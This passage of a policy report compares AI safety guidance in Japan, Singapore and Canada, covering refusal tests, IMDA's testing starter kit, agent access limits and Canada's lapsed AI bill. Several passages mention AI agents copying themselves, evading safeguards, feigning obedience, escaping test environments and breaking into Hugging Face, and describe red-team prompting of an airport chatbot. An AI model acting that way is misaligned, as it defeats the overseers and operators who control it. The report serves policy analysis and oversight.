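Neither guide mentions safety cases. The closest concept is verifiability, which requires records that would let somebody check the other perspectives. A safety case would need the same records, but nobody has to use them to argue that a system is safe enough. Version 1.20 suggests that evaluators check whether executives have decided how much risk to accept. J-AISI leaves that level to each company, so the check matches only a small part of a company framework and involves no published thresholds.

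The evaluation guide covers weapons mainly through a refusal test, in which the evaluator enters prompts about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and checks that the system does not provide the information. A model with no knowledge of weapons would pass, and so would one that has extensive knowledge but is trained to refuse. A capability test is meant to distinguish the two, because the second becomes dangerous if someone jailbreaks or steals it. J-AISI also asks developers to check their data for information useful for terrorism, which bears on the model's knowledge but does not test the model itself.

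The guide's scope partly explains the gap. It deals mainly with effects on users and, since version 1.20, on the outside systems that an AI system connects to, so harm to the victims of a biological attack would usually fall outside it. The guide's intended readers are another reason. A company that builds a chatbot on an American model can test whether the chatbot refuses, but it is in a poor position to measure how much the underlying model would help someone make a weapon. This explanation is weaker for companies that train their own models, which J-AISI's guide also addresses.

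Loss of control gets more attention. The appendix to version 1.20 lists agents that copy themselves until nobody can manage their number, evade their safeguards, seize access rights or pretend to be obedient. Company frameworks and the Hiroshima code include similar dangers. The corresponding checks are practical, and the most relevant one for self-copying is whether the developer can see how many agents are running. This would help a company notice a problem, but not determine beforehand whether its model could cause one.

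### Speed and consequences

J-AISI says it revises the guides as necessary because of the pace of change. It published three versions of the evaluation guide in 22 months, and the third covers agents, which the first barely mentioned. It could make these revisions without a vote in the Diet. South Korea's binding safety notice, by contrast, was still a draft in August 2026. A statute that had fixed the ten perspectives of 2024 would now omit the checks that matter most for agents.

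Soft law can also be more detailed than legislation. A legislator would hesitate to write rules about encrypted reasoning logs while experts disagree over whether anyone should keep them, but J-AISI can describe the disagreement and suggest a compromise. Companies may be more open with an institute that cannot fine them, though the task force's report does not show whether this has happened.

But easy revision is only useful if the revisions address the right risks. The sources for version 1.20 include the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which discusses severe risks from advanced AI. J-AISI therefore had the material to write about dangerous capabilities, and slow legislation cannot explain why it limited its coverage of weapons to a refusal test.

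The more serious objection is that developers don't have to act on a bad result. If a developer applied the evaluation guide in full and found that its model answered half of all requests for help with a chemical weapon, neither the guide nor the Promotion Act would require it to tell J-AISI, fix the model or postpone the release. The government could study the case under Article 16 and offer advice, but the Act ties that work to improper uses that have already harmed people.

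Reputation and the courts put some pressure on companies. If evaluation records can show that a company was careful, they can presumably also show that a company knew about a danger and ignored it. A bad result would then damage the company, but only after somebody had been harmed and sued. That risk might also discourage companies from running tests whose results they would rather not have on file, and they could skip those tests because both guides are voluntary.

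Japan has since joined the Paris Call, which includes a promise of strict compliance with national standards. Neither of J-AISI's guides could serve as such a standard in its current form, because nobody can comply strictly with a list of questions that has no right answers. The task force's idea of mandatory minimum standards would help. J-AISI's *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) lists conformity assessment, the formal checking of products against a standard, among the institute's activities. For frontier models, officials would first have to decide which abilities to measure.

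## Singapore's testing-centred guidance

Singapore's officials have written voluntary guidance that helps businesses choose their own pass marks for AI tests, prepare the questions and score the answers. Most of it comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that also promotes the use of AI by business. The officials have not set a general pass mark, and neither has J-AISI, although the Japanese companies that tried its testing software wanted one.

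### AI Verify and the nine dimensions

In 2019 IMDA published its first Model AI Governance Framework, a set of principles and advice for companies. A company that says it follows a principle such as fairness has little evidence to show a sceptical customer. In May 2022 IMDA released AI Verify, a testing framework with its own software, to help companies produce that evidence.

AI Verify covers 11 principles, including safety, fairness, robustness and human oversight. It combines technical tests, in which the software measures how a model behaves, with process checks, in which the company records its own procedures, such as whether it regularly tests for possible harms. The software runs on the company's computers and produces a report that the company can share with shareholders. IMDA says on its website that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a system is safe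 or free from bias. A good report is evidence about a system, but companies do not need one to launch a product.

The toolkit suits models that sort or predict, such as one that scores loan applicants from a table of data. It cannot test generative AI. ChatGPT appeared six months after the toolkit's release, and IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up to develop the tools, responded with a new Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI. They took comments on a draft until 15 March 2024. The framework has nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (showing where a piece of content came from), research on safety and alignment, and AI for the public good.

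As in South Korea, the overlap with company safety frameworks on testing, security and incidents is weak evidence of borrowing. None of the nine headings covers when a developer should hold a model back. The Seoul commitments cannot have been a source for the draft, because companies made them two months after the consultation closed. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks that the drafters could have read.

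### The assurance pilot

To develop the dimension on testing and assurance, IMDA and the Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, drawn from Singapore and eight other places (AI Verify Foundation, *Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). The firms tested finished applications, such as a chatbot on a company's website, rather than the general-purpose models they were built on.

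One of these applications was AskMax, the chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Changi Airport. The airport and the testing firm Prism Eval agreed to test for six kinds of bad behaviour, including misinformation, hate and help with illegal activities. Prism Eval's software wrote hostile prompts, used another language model to score the chatbot's replies, and rewrote the prompts according to the scores. Adapting the prompts, as real attackers do, can reveal weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss.

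Rare failures are also hard to find with fixed questions because so many questions are needed. Citing the pilot, IMDA gives the example of an application that fails once in 10,000 prompts, and estimates that detecting this with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts for each risk. That figure is too low. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. The higher figure strengthens IMDA's conclusion that testing by volume alone is often impractical and that companies should add red teaming.

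### One test from start to finish

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* turned these lessons into a procedure for testing applications built on large language models (LLMs). The consultation draft covered four risks, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore opens for scrutiny its 'starter kit' for generative AI apps*. Version 1.0, published in January 2026, covers five: hallucination (made-up or wrong answers), biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A company decides which risks matter for its application, sets a pass mark for each, runs the tests and assesses the results.

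Suppose a shop wants to launch a customer-service chatbot and worries that it will hallucinate. If the chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund period, the customer may lose money, and the shop may have to honour what the chatbot said.

The shop first needs a list of questions with the correct answer to each. The list should include common questions and those where an error would do the most harm. As a rule of thumb, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Staff can write them by hand or generate them from the shop's own documents. The shop also needs some questions that the chatbot should decline. IMDA's example is whether parents should be responsible for their child's crimes.

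Choosing a measure is difficult because two sentences can use different words and mean the same thing. One common score, F1, is twice the number of words that two answers share, divided by the total number of words in both. Here are two invented replies, scored against the correct answer "Refunds are available within 21 days".

| Chatbot's reply | Correct? | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| "Refunds are available within 12 days" | No | (2 × 5) ÷ (6 + 6) = 0.83 |
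| "You can return it within three weeks" | Yes | (2 × 1) ÷ (7 + 6) = 0.15 |

The wrong reply scores much higher than the right one, so for free text the kit also offers measures that compare meaning. Some of these use another language model as the judge. That model may have the faults it is supposed to detect, so IMDA wants human experts to check a sample of its decisions, especially when the stakes are high.

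Finally, the shop compares the result with its pass mark. If it required 95% accuracy and the chatbot answered 96 of 100 questions correctly, the chatbot passes. But that score is compatible with a true accuracy between about 90% and 98%, so the chatbot's true accuracy could still be below the pass mark. IMDA therefore recommends repeating tests, since the same chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

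If the chatbot fails, the shop tests its parts separately to see whether, for example, the software is retrieving the wrong document. IMDA considers these tests useful even after a pass, because a chatbot can give the right answer despite looking in the wrong place. The shop can do much of the testing with Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's free toolkit for testing language models. The Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows Moonshot grading an application from A to E.

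### What IMDA means by a threshold

IMDA calls the pass mark a "threshold", but companies want to reach it, unlike a capability threshold. As models improve, they will probably pass hallucination tests more easily, and they will also come closer to capability thresholds.

IMDA does not set one threshold for everyone because a medical application needs to be more accurate than one that writes poems. It asks each organisation to set its own threshold before testing, to prevent "moving goalposts". The organisation may revise the threshold afterwards, and may lower it if it can justify doing so, for instance because it has added another safeguard. Anthropic dropped a similar rule for its most important evaluations, but it's easier to specify a test of answers about refunds than a test of whether a model could help to build a weapon.

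Under the kit, a company can set the threshold by comparing the application with a human doing the same job, rival products, its own previous version or the underlying model. For illegal content such as terrorist material, and for high-stakes topics such as self-harm, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", meaning no failures at all on the benchmark. A company whose application fails should fix it and test again until it passes. This is the closest the kit comes to an if-then commitment. IMDA warns that an application that has passed may still produce such content in unusual cases.

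GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, offers government bodies a testing service called Litmus, which has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses. An application could give 80 unsafe responses to the full set and still meet that threshold. GovTech accepts this because most users of a government chatbot are not determined attackers. However, even one piece of harmful specialised advice requires an investigation, whatever the overall score.

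The kit lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as examples of undesirable content. As in J-AISI's evaluation guide, the tester checks whether the application produces forbidden material and does not measure the underlying model's knowledge.

### Limits on an agent before it starts work

On 22 January 2026 Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched a framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry (MDDI) also promised separate guidelines for testing agents. IMDA published version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

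An agent that can change a database or make a payment can turn a wrong answer into a wrong action. IMDA asks companies to consider how bad an error would be, which depends on such things as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether anyone can undo its actions. They should also consider how likely an error is, which rises with the agent's freedom, the complexity of its task and its exposure to untrusted websites. The company then sets limits in advance:

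- *Access.* The agent gets only the tools and data it needs. A coding assistant that already has up-to-date documentation may not need a general web search.
- *Autonomy.* For routine work, the agent follows a written procedure instead of planning every step itself.
- *Area of impact.* The agent does risky work in a closed environment with little access to networks or data, and staff have a way to take it offline.

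IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to instructions given to the agent. An attacker may be able to get an agent to ignore an instruction not to make payments, but the agent can't make them if it has no connection to the payment system. IMDA also says people should approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Since people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them carefully, version 1.5 suggests monitoring how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. The company decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

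Version 1.5 includes case studies of companies that have done this. Dayos, a business-software company based in Singapore, scored each type of request to its own IT help desk by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically check each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer later audits a sample |
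| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

Dayos intends to reconsider the last row as safeguards improve and prove themselves in real use.

Under IMDA's framework, the restrictions come first and the company relaxes them as it gains confidence, which reverses the order of an if-then commitment. GovTech started in October 2025 by giving coding agents only to its own staff, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging and tested its controls before starting to extend the agents to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

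Putting the restrictions first helps because an access limit still works if the tests have underestimated the agent, whereas a capability threshold has no effect until a test detects the capability. But a capable agent can sometimes get around an access limit, as happened when agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026.

The case study from the drug company MSD comes closer to an if-then commitment. MSD sorts agents into five levels of independence, with heavier review at higher levels, and is building software to enforce its policies before it enables the highest ones. So if an agent is to reach a given level, certain safeguards must exist first. But the trigger is a permission that MSD grants, so MSD can avoid the duty by withholding it. A developer that finds its model can design a pathogen cannot avoid a commitment triggered by that finding in the same way.

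Cyber Sierra, which automates compliance paperwork, has a numerical rule for stopping. Its agent fills in security questionnaires and reviews its own drafts, and the software ends the task if a draft has not passed two kinds of check within three attempts. This is an if-then rule, but it stops a single task, not the development of a model.

### Joint tests with other institutes

Singapore's safety institute tests agents with other members of the international network of institutes. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the network's third exercise, which covered AI agents and followed exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. All five countries in this report took part, along with Australia, France, Kenya and the European Commission. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The teams tested open-weight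 and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks.

The exercise was mainly about how to test agents, but it also found that they had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Human and automated judges sometimes disagreed about whether an agent had done wrong. Singapore AISI followed up on the data-handling problem in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, which traces some failures to agents not understanding how sensitive the information was or who would see it.

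The Singaporean and Korean institutes then wrote 12 more realistic tasks, in areas such as customer service and office work, for the joint test that South Korea's institute reported in June 2026. Some agents did the job but leaked data, so Singapore AISI concludes that correctness alone is not enough to judge an agent's safety. As a hypothetical example, a test that checks only whether an agent sent the right invoice would pass an agent that also attached another customer's records.

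In late 2024 IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a testing organisation, also brought together experts from nine Asian countries to test language models for cultural bias. The experts worked in their own languages and covered cultures that most tests neglect. They found bias in responses to both everyday and adversarial prompts, and gender bias was the most common kind. IMDA is now developing benchmarks for Singapore and Southeast Asia, because the established benchmark it recommends for harmful content reflects Western norms. This is a fairly pure case of what Acharya calls localisation, because the testing method stays the same while local experts rewrite the content.

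### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's officials have dealt with severe risks mainly by convening researchers. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore and drew up *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), building on existing research agendas, including those of UK AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The document divides research into three areas: assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after release. It holds that risk assessment should inform decisions about development and release, which is also the purpose of thresholds and safety cases. But it is a research agenda, so it sets no thresholds for developers and does not require them to write safety cases.

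The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), is more specific about thresholds. Its priorities for biological and chemical security include uplift studies paired with "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk". On loss of control, it calls for research to define "clear, operationalizable red lines". More than two years after ministers at Seoul planned to work on shared thresholds, a large group of experts still listed them as a research problem. Safety cases are less prominent. The closest section, on assessing the safety of whole systems, includes work on how organisations escalate concerns and report incidents.

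IMDA's Lee Wan Sie sat on the steering committee, and other IMDA staff helped to coordinate the writing. Bengio and colleagues call the result a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", so it does not commit the Singapore government to thresholds. IMDA's involvement shows that it knew the ideas well in the same months that it was revising guidance in which they hardly appear.

### How companies took part

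Companies helped to write almost all of this guidance. IMDA consulted AWS, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others, on AI Verify. Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce help set the strategic direction of the AI Verify Foundation as premier members. More than 60 companies commented on the starter kit. Those thanked for help with the agentic framework include Google, Microsoft, Tencent and several banks, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

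The official texts refer to a lot of company material, but it is engineering advice. IMDA credits Anthropic and Stanford University for some of its guidance on test data. The further reading for the agentic framework includes Anthropic's article on evaluating agents, OpenAI's guide to building them and Google's approach to securing them, but no company safety framework. The closest item is Google's annual report on responsible AI.

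By the tests for borrowing, Singapore took ideas from AI companies and cited them openly, but it took advice on evaluation rather than rules on when to stop training. The most likely reason is the audience. A bank that wants to use an agent can apply Anthropic's evaluation advice right away, but it has no use for a rule about Anthropic's own training.

### Applications or models

The first argument for testing applications is that they are what people use. The AI Verify Foundation also argues that risk depends heavily on the setting, since a clinic can tolerate fewer errors than a customer-service desk. An application can also fail at more points than a model alone, because it connects the model to a company's own data and procedures.

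Some failures exist only at this level. When the consultancy Knovel tested an internal assistant at City Developments Limited, a property company, it logged in as users with restricted access and asked for information those users had no right to see. No model developer could have run that test in advance, because the access rights belong to the property company. Singapore also has a practical reason to test at this level, since many of its businesses deploy models developed by others.

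The objection is that some of the worst dangers do not involve such applications. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon will use a general-purpose model, or download an open-weight one and remove its refusals, rather than ask an airport chatbot. This would be no harder even if every application in Singapore passed every test in the starter kit.

The starter kit relies on developers to have dealt with the model's risks. IMDA treats the developers' own test results as evidence of how likely an application is to cause harm. One threshold it suggests is that an application should be at least as safe as its underlying model. An application built on a dangerous model can meet this threshold and be just as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that models with biological and chemical abilities above PhD level on some benchmarks are already in circulation, and that people can consistently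 get around their safeguards.

A deploying company has some influence over developers. IMDA advises that companies buying agents should ask suppliers to disclose what the agents can do, and should use an agent for less if the supplier offers too little control. A large bank could also ask to see the developer's safety case before signing a contract. But a bank will look for risks to its own customers and systems, and has little reason to turn down a good product because someone else might use the same model to start an epidemic.

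## Canada's voluntary code and the lapse of its AI bill

Canadian officials also started with voluntary guidance, but they meant it to last only until Parliament passed a law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of certain AI systems, with fines and criminal offences for those that did not. It lapsed in January 2025, and Parliament has not replaced it. The voluntary code from September 2023 is still the main Canadian guidance for companies that build general-purpose AI.

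### A code for developers and managers

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched the code on 27 September 2023. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), had consulted on it from early August to mid-September and received recommendations from 92 respondents, according to a summary in the OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026). The code covers generative AI systems with general-purpose abilities, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, but not narrow tools such as grammar checkers.

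Companies that sign ISED's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023) commit to working towards six outcomes:

- *Accountability.* Companies understand their role, manage their risks and share information with other companies.
- *Safety.* They assess risks and put the necessary safeguards in place before deployment.
- *Fairness and equity.* They look for possible unfairness, and deal with it, during development and after release.
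- *Transparency.* They publish enough for consumers to make informed choices and for experts to judge whether the company has dealt with the risks.
- *Human oversight and monitoring.* They watch how people use a system and update it when problems appear.
- *Validity and robustness.* The system works as intended and resists cyberattacks, and the company understands how it behaves in the situations it is likely to meet.

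The code lists eighteen measures for achieving these outcomes. It divides them between developers, who prepare the data and build and test the model, and managers, who put a system into operation, control access to it and monitor it. A company can be both a developer and a manager.

| Who takes on the task | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Developers and managers of every covered system | Set up risk management in proportion to the risk; share information with companies in other roles; assess foreseeable harm, including malicious use |
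| Developers | Check for harm before releasing a new version; keep a database of reported incidents and issue updates |
| Managers | Monitor the system for harm once it is in use; tell the developer or restrict use |
| Companies behind systems open to the public | Arrange outside audits before release; describe the system's abilities and limits; offer a free way to detect its output, such as a watermark; describe the training data |

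A system that anyone can use will be misused more, so the code's extra measures for public systems make sense. But the code therefore has the fewest measures for models that only a developer's own staff use. Those models have become a bigger worry since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Fourteen organisations had signed the code by early November 2023, including Cohere, the country's best-known developer of large language models, the software companies OpenText and BlackBerry, and two research institutes. Eight more, including IBM, followed in December (Khan, 2023, *Eight more companies sign on to Canada's voluntary AI code of conduct*). Another eight joined in May 2024, according to E-TIPS Newsletter's *Canada's voluntary AI code of conduct* (2024). By November 2024 the list included Mastercard and the phone company TELUS. Six organisations were joining 40 existing signatories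 when ISED published a guide to help managers apply the code, according to the National Law Review's *Canada announces refreshed advisory council*.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the signatories named in these announcements. Many of the named signatories mainly use or adapt other companies' models, so the tasks for developers, which matter most for severe risks, apply to few of the companies that could cause those risks.

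Nobody is responsible for checking whether signatories keep their promises. The code does not require them to report to ISED and sets no penalty for breaking it. An outside auditor may examine a public system before release, but the company arranges the audit and decides what to do about the findings.

### No thresholds, and an older source

Champagne launched the code in the same month that Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, about three months before OpenAI published its framework and eight months before Google DeepMind did. The consultation had begun in August, so no published company framework could have shaped officials' initial questions.

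The code's main source was domestic. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, states that the code follows the six principles in the government's companion document to AIDA. The code was an early, optional version of a bill that ministers had already drafted. Leading companies' July 2023 promises to the White House may have been a second source, since they also included red teaming and watermarks for audio and images. However, both ideas were common that summer, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence.

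The code contains no capability threshold. Its measures apply to general-purpose systems, and more of them apply if the public can use the system. A developer has to assess "reasonably foreseeable" harm, but the code names no dangerous capability to test for. Its examples of harm are bias, fake images and voices, and damage to democratic institutions. It does not mention biological weapons, although the G7's Hiroshima code, which Canada helped to negotiate, mentioned them a month later.

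The safety outcome resembles an if-then rule, because safeguards "needed to ensure safe operation" must be in place before deployment. This seems to imply that a developer without adequate safeguards should not deploy, but that isn't explicit in the code, which also doesn't define safe operation. A month later, British officials wrote a much clearer version in their paper on frontier AI, including a pause in training when safeguards are missing.

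The code asks signatories to assess harm, reduce it and, for public systems, publish a description of what they did. It does not require them to make a safety case, which would argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The code's timing partly excuses its lack of capability thresholds. Anthropic's policy appeared when the Canadian drafters had only days or weeks left, and they could hardly have rebuilt their text around it. Officials have had more than three years since then. The guide that ISED later published was for managers, who are poorly placed to test a model for dangerous abilities. It sets no thresholds itself but points readers to foreign documents, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most capable models define levels of severe risk in advance.

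### A bill built on high-impact uses

The government tabled AIDA in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT launched. It was the third part of Bill C-27, whose other two parts would have updated Canada's privacy law. As Attard-Frost (2025) explains in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, AIDA would have required companies that developed, supplied or ran "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce risks, keep records and disclose key information. A new AI and Data Commissioner would have enforced the rules.

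The high-impact tier was based on how AI systems are used and was meant for those with the greatest effect on health, safety and human rights. The bill left the criteria to later regulations, so members of Parliament had to debate the duties without knowing which systems they would apply to.

ChatGPT made the gap more obvious, because a model that writes emails, gives medical advice and screens job applications has no single use to classify. The House of Commons approved C-27 in principle in April 2023 and sent it to the industry committee. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) reports that Champagne unexpectedly described a set of amendments orally at the committee's first meeting on the bill. The government put forward its proposals in November 2023, 17 months after tabling the bill.

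The proposals listed classes of high-impact use, such as AI in the provision of services, and added duties for general-purpose systems. A witness told the committee that both parts were "mirroring what's in the EU", according to testimony republished on openparliament.ca. By that account, Canada was borrowing from another government, as South Korea did with its compute threshold, and not from AI companies.

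The new category would have covered developers like OpenAI, but it was based on the range of tasks a system could do, not on how dangerous those tasks were. It would have included a weak chatbot that wrote poems and summarised reports, but might have excluded a specialised model that designed toxins. Regulations could have added a threshold later, since the bill left so much to them.

### Why the bill died

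Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended the session and every unfinished bill. These included C-27, which the committee was still reviewing clause by clause, according to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*. The bill had been before Parliament for 31 months by then, and most explanations of its failure concern why it took so long.

Many critics blame AIDA's failure on the way the government wrote it. ISED held no public consultation before tabling the bill, and AIDA's inclusion in C-27 surprised Canadian AI researchers. The department later held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on C-27, nine of them with civil society groups. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) says the government "engaged extensively with stakeholders", which is consistent with these figures if most of the stakeholders were companies.

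The groups left out objected in committee, which heard 137 witnesses and received 113 briefs. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted a bill that started from workers' and privacy rights. Writers, directors and music companies thought the bill would not protect creative workers from generative AI. Amnesty International thought its human rights protections were too weak. The Assembly of First Nations warned that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations while drafting the bill.

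Oversight was also weak, because the commissioner would have answered to the minister of ISED, the department charged with making Canadian industry more competitive, and the minister could decide how much authority to delegate. Brandusescu and Sieber compare this with nuclear power, where regulators that also promoted the industry became the standard example of a conflict of interest. South Korea's AI Basic Act also gives one ministry both roles. Britain had separated them for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster.

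Industry had different complaints. A March 2024 brief, catalogued as *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), objected to the definition of high-impact and the wording of the proposed classes. Mondaq's commentary *The demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* argues that the bill should have covered government bodies, whose use of AI can be a matter of life or death. It also questions whether Ottawa had the constitutional power to enact all of it, since a federal law can't reach a professor doing basic AI research at a university. That objection would probably be weaker against a narrow law on weapons and national security, which are closer to established federal powers.

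Supporters thought the bill's faults could be fixed. The witness who saw the EU's influence called the list of high-impact uses a good start that needed some rewording. Another witness, whose testimony is also on openparliament.ca, wanted Parliament to move quickly with adjusted amendments.

The late amendments look like the most important single mistake. Unions and rights groups wanted stronger duties and companies wanted narrower definitions, so the government would have had trouble satisfying both anyway. But by withholding the central definition for 17 months, it gave everyone a reason to restart the argument. The Canadian Union of Public Employees asked for more time to study the changes, but too little time was left.

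None of these complaints concerns AIDA's lack of capability thresholds. Brandusescu and Sieber are wary of the idea of AI safety because they think it draws attention to technical performance and away from inequality, privacy and the environment. Adding a test for biological weapons abilities to AIDA would have won the bill few extra votes.

### The safety institute and Cohere

ISED announced the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, when, according to Brandusescu and Sieber, the department was confident that C-27 would pass. The bill died two months later, leaving Canada with an institute to study AI risks but no AI law for its findings to support. At its launch, the institute divided its work between research that scientists propose through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and projects that the government directs.

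Part of the institute's public testing record comes from the international network's joint exercise on AI agents. Like UK AISI, it can study a model before release only if the developer agrees. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in 2025, was asked about existential risk at a Montreal conference in September 2026. He pointed to the institute and said that Canada had "already taken a lot of action". He did not say whether he believed that AI poses such a risk, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

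Canada's own frontier commitments come from a company, Cohere, which signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework in February 2025, just before the deadline. Because Cohere sells mainly to businesses, the framework weighs how likely and how severe a harm would be in the settings where customers use its models, whereas Anthropic's policy is organised around levels of dangerous capability. Cohere's approach is reasonable for a company whose models are behind the most capable ones, but it gives less warning if its models catch up.

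Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, has consistently kept this emphasis. In 2023 Gomez welcomed the voluntary code and named bias and human oversight as the issues to address. In September 2026, after Amodei called for companies to slow down together, Gomez objected to a few Silicon Valley companies "setting the bar" and described their estimates of extinction risk as gut feeling presented as mathematics. Gomez wanted rules based on existing technology and what people can foresee in the near future.

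The complaint about the numbers is fair, because nobody has a sound method for calculating the probability of extinction. It is a weaker objection to capability thresholds, since a developer can test whether a model helps novices make a pathogen without estimating that probability. Gomez's worry about large companies writing rules that suit themselves is harder to dismiss, and it is a reason for a government to write its own thresholds instead of leaving the job to Anthropic or OpenAI.

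### "AI for All"

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) is 50 pages long and mostly about adoption. About 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in 2024–25, and the government wants 60% to do so by 2034. The strategy treats public distrust as the main obstacle to adoption, as half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

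Safety therefore comes first among the strategy's six pillars, as a means of getting people to use AI. The measures that bear on frontier models are these:

- C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, to track emerging risks, do technical research and run "transparent evaluations" of models.
- Work with frontier AI companies and other countries to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats.
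- A Canada Trusted AI Certification programme, to help people identify trustworthy products.
- Renewed funding for the AI work of the Standards Council of Canada, which supports testing and certification.

The word "transparent" could be the most useful part. If the institute published results under the models' names, Canadians would learn more about particular products than readers can from the British institute's trends report or South Korea's first detailed test report. But the strategy does not define "transparent", and companies that voluntarily share unreleased models may make anonymity a condition.

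The strategy gives the same amount, C$50 million, to a programme that helps artists and other creators use AI, and four times as much to a first set of health projects. In September 2026 Solomon announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that is trying to build a new kind of AI that is trustworthy by design. If it succeeds, developers will have a safer method available but will not be required to use it.

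The safety pillar sets no threshold and gives developers of frontier models no duties. The institute gains no right to see models before release, and the pillar requires no consequences for a bad evaluation. The promise to "proactively work with" frontier companies leaves them free to refuse. Certification might add some commercial pressure, but it is meant to help customers choose products, so it has the same limit as Singapore's application tests.

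Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reports that the opposition Conservatives and independent experts called the strategy "very short on details". That criticism is fair on frontier models, since the strategy contains one sentence about working with their developers and nothing about what the government wants from them.

### The bills on privacy and online harms

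The strategy's firmest promises were laws on privacy and online safety. The Prime Minister of Canada described stronger privacy protection, including against deepfakes and the use of personal data to set prices, and an online safety regime for people who use social media and chatbots. By September ministers had proposed a new privacy law and a Safe Social Media Act. A single regulator, the Canadian Digital Safety Commission, would oversee much of both. Neither proposal was law yet, according to *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (McLauchlan, 2026).

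The commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue. Solomon promised "billions of dollars in fines", but a C$1 billion fine at 3% requires revenue of about C$33 billion, so only the largest companies could be fined that much. The maximum penalty is still far higher than South Korea's, which is about US$21,000.

These bills would be the first Canadian laws since AIDA lapsed to put real pressure on companies such as OpenAI, but as ministers have described them, they deal with what a service does to its users and their data. The commission would handle a case in which a chatbot mishandled a teenager's private messages. Going by those descriptions, neither bill has a rule about the risk that the same model might help somebody attack a power station and harm people who never used it. They also have no rule about models that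 are still in training or that might be stolen.

Despite its faults, AIDA would have created legal duties specific to general-purpose systems. The government is now legislating on privacy and online harm, where the public is already angry, and relying on the institute and voluntary promises for the rest. Even in its framework for data centres, published that same month, the government asks companies to follow responsible practices but does not require them to.

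### A stability board without a Canadian regulator

Canada's later moves on frontier AI have almost all been international. In September 2026 Carney told Bloomberg that the world needed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for cross-border risks and recommend standards to national authorities. The same month, Canada was among 20 countries that called for stronger oversight of AI during the UN General Assembly, while the United States rejected any push to regulate (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In November Canada and Cohere signed the Paris Call. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that countries needed to set up a global board very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

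There is a good case for acting internationally first. The developers that worry Canadian ministers are mostly American, and a medium-sized country that acts alone risks retaliation or loss of access, which British ministers also fear. An international board could set one list of capability thresholds and one way of testing for them, which governments failed to produce after the Seoul summit.

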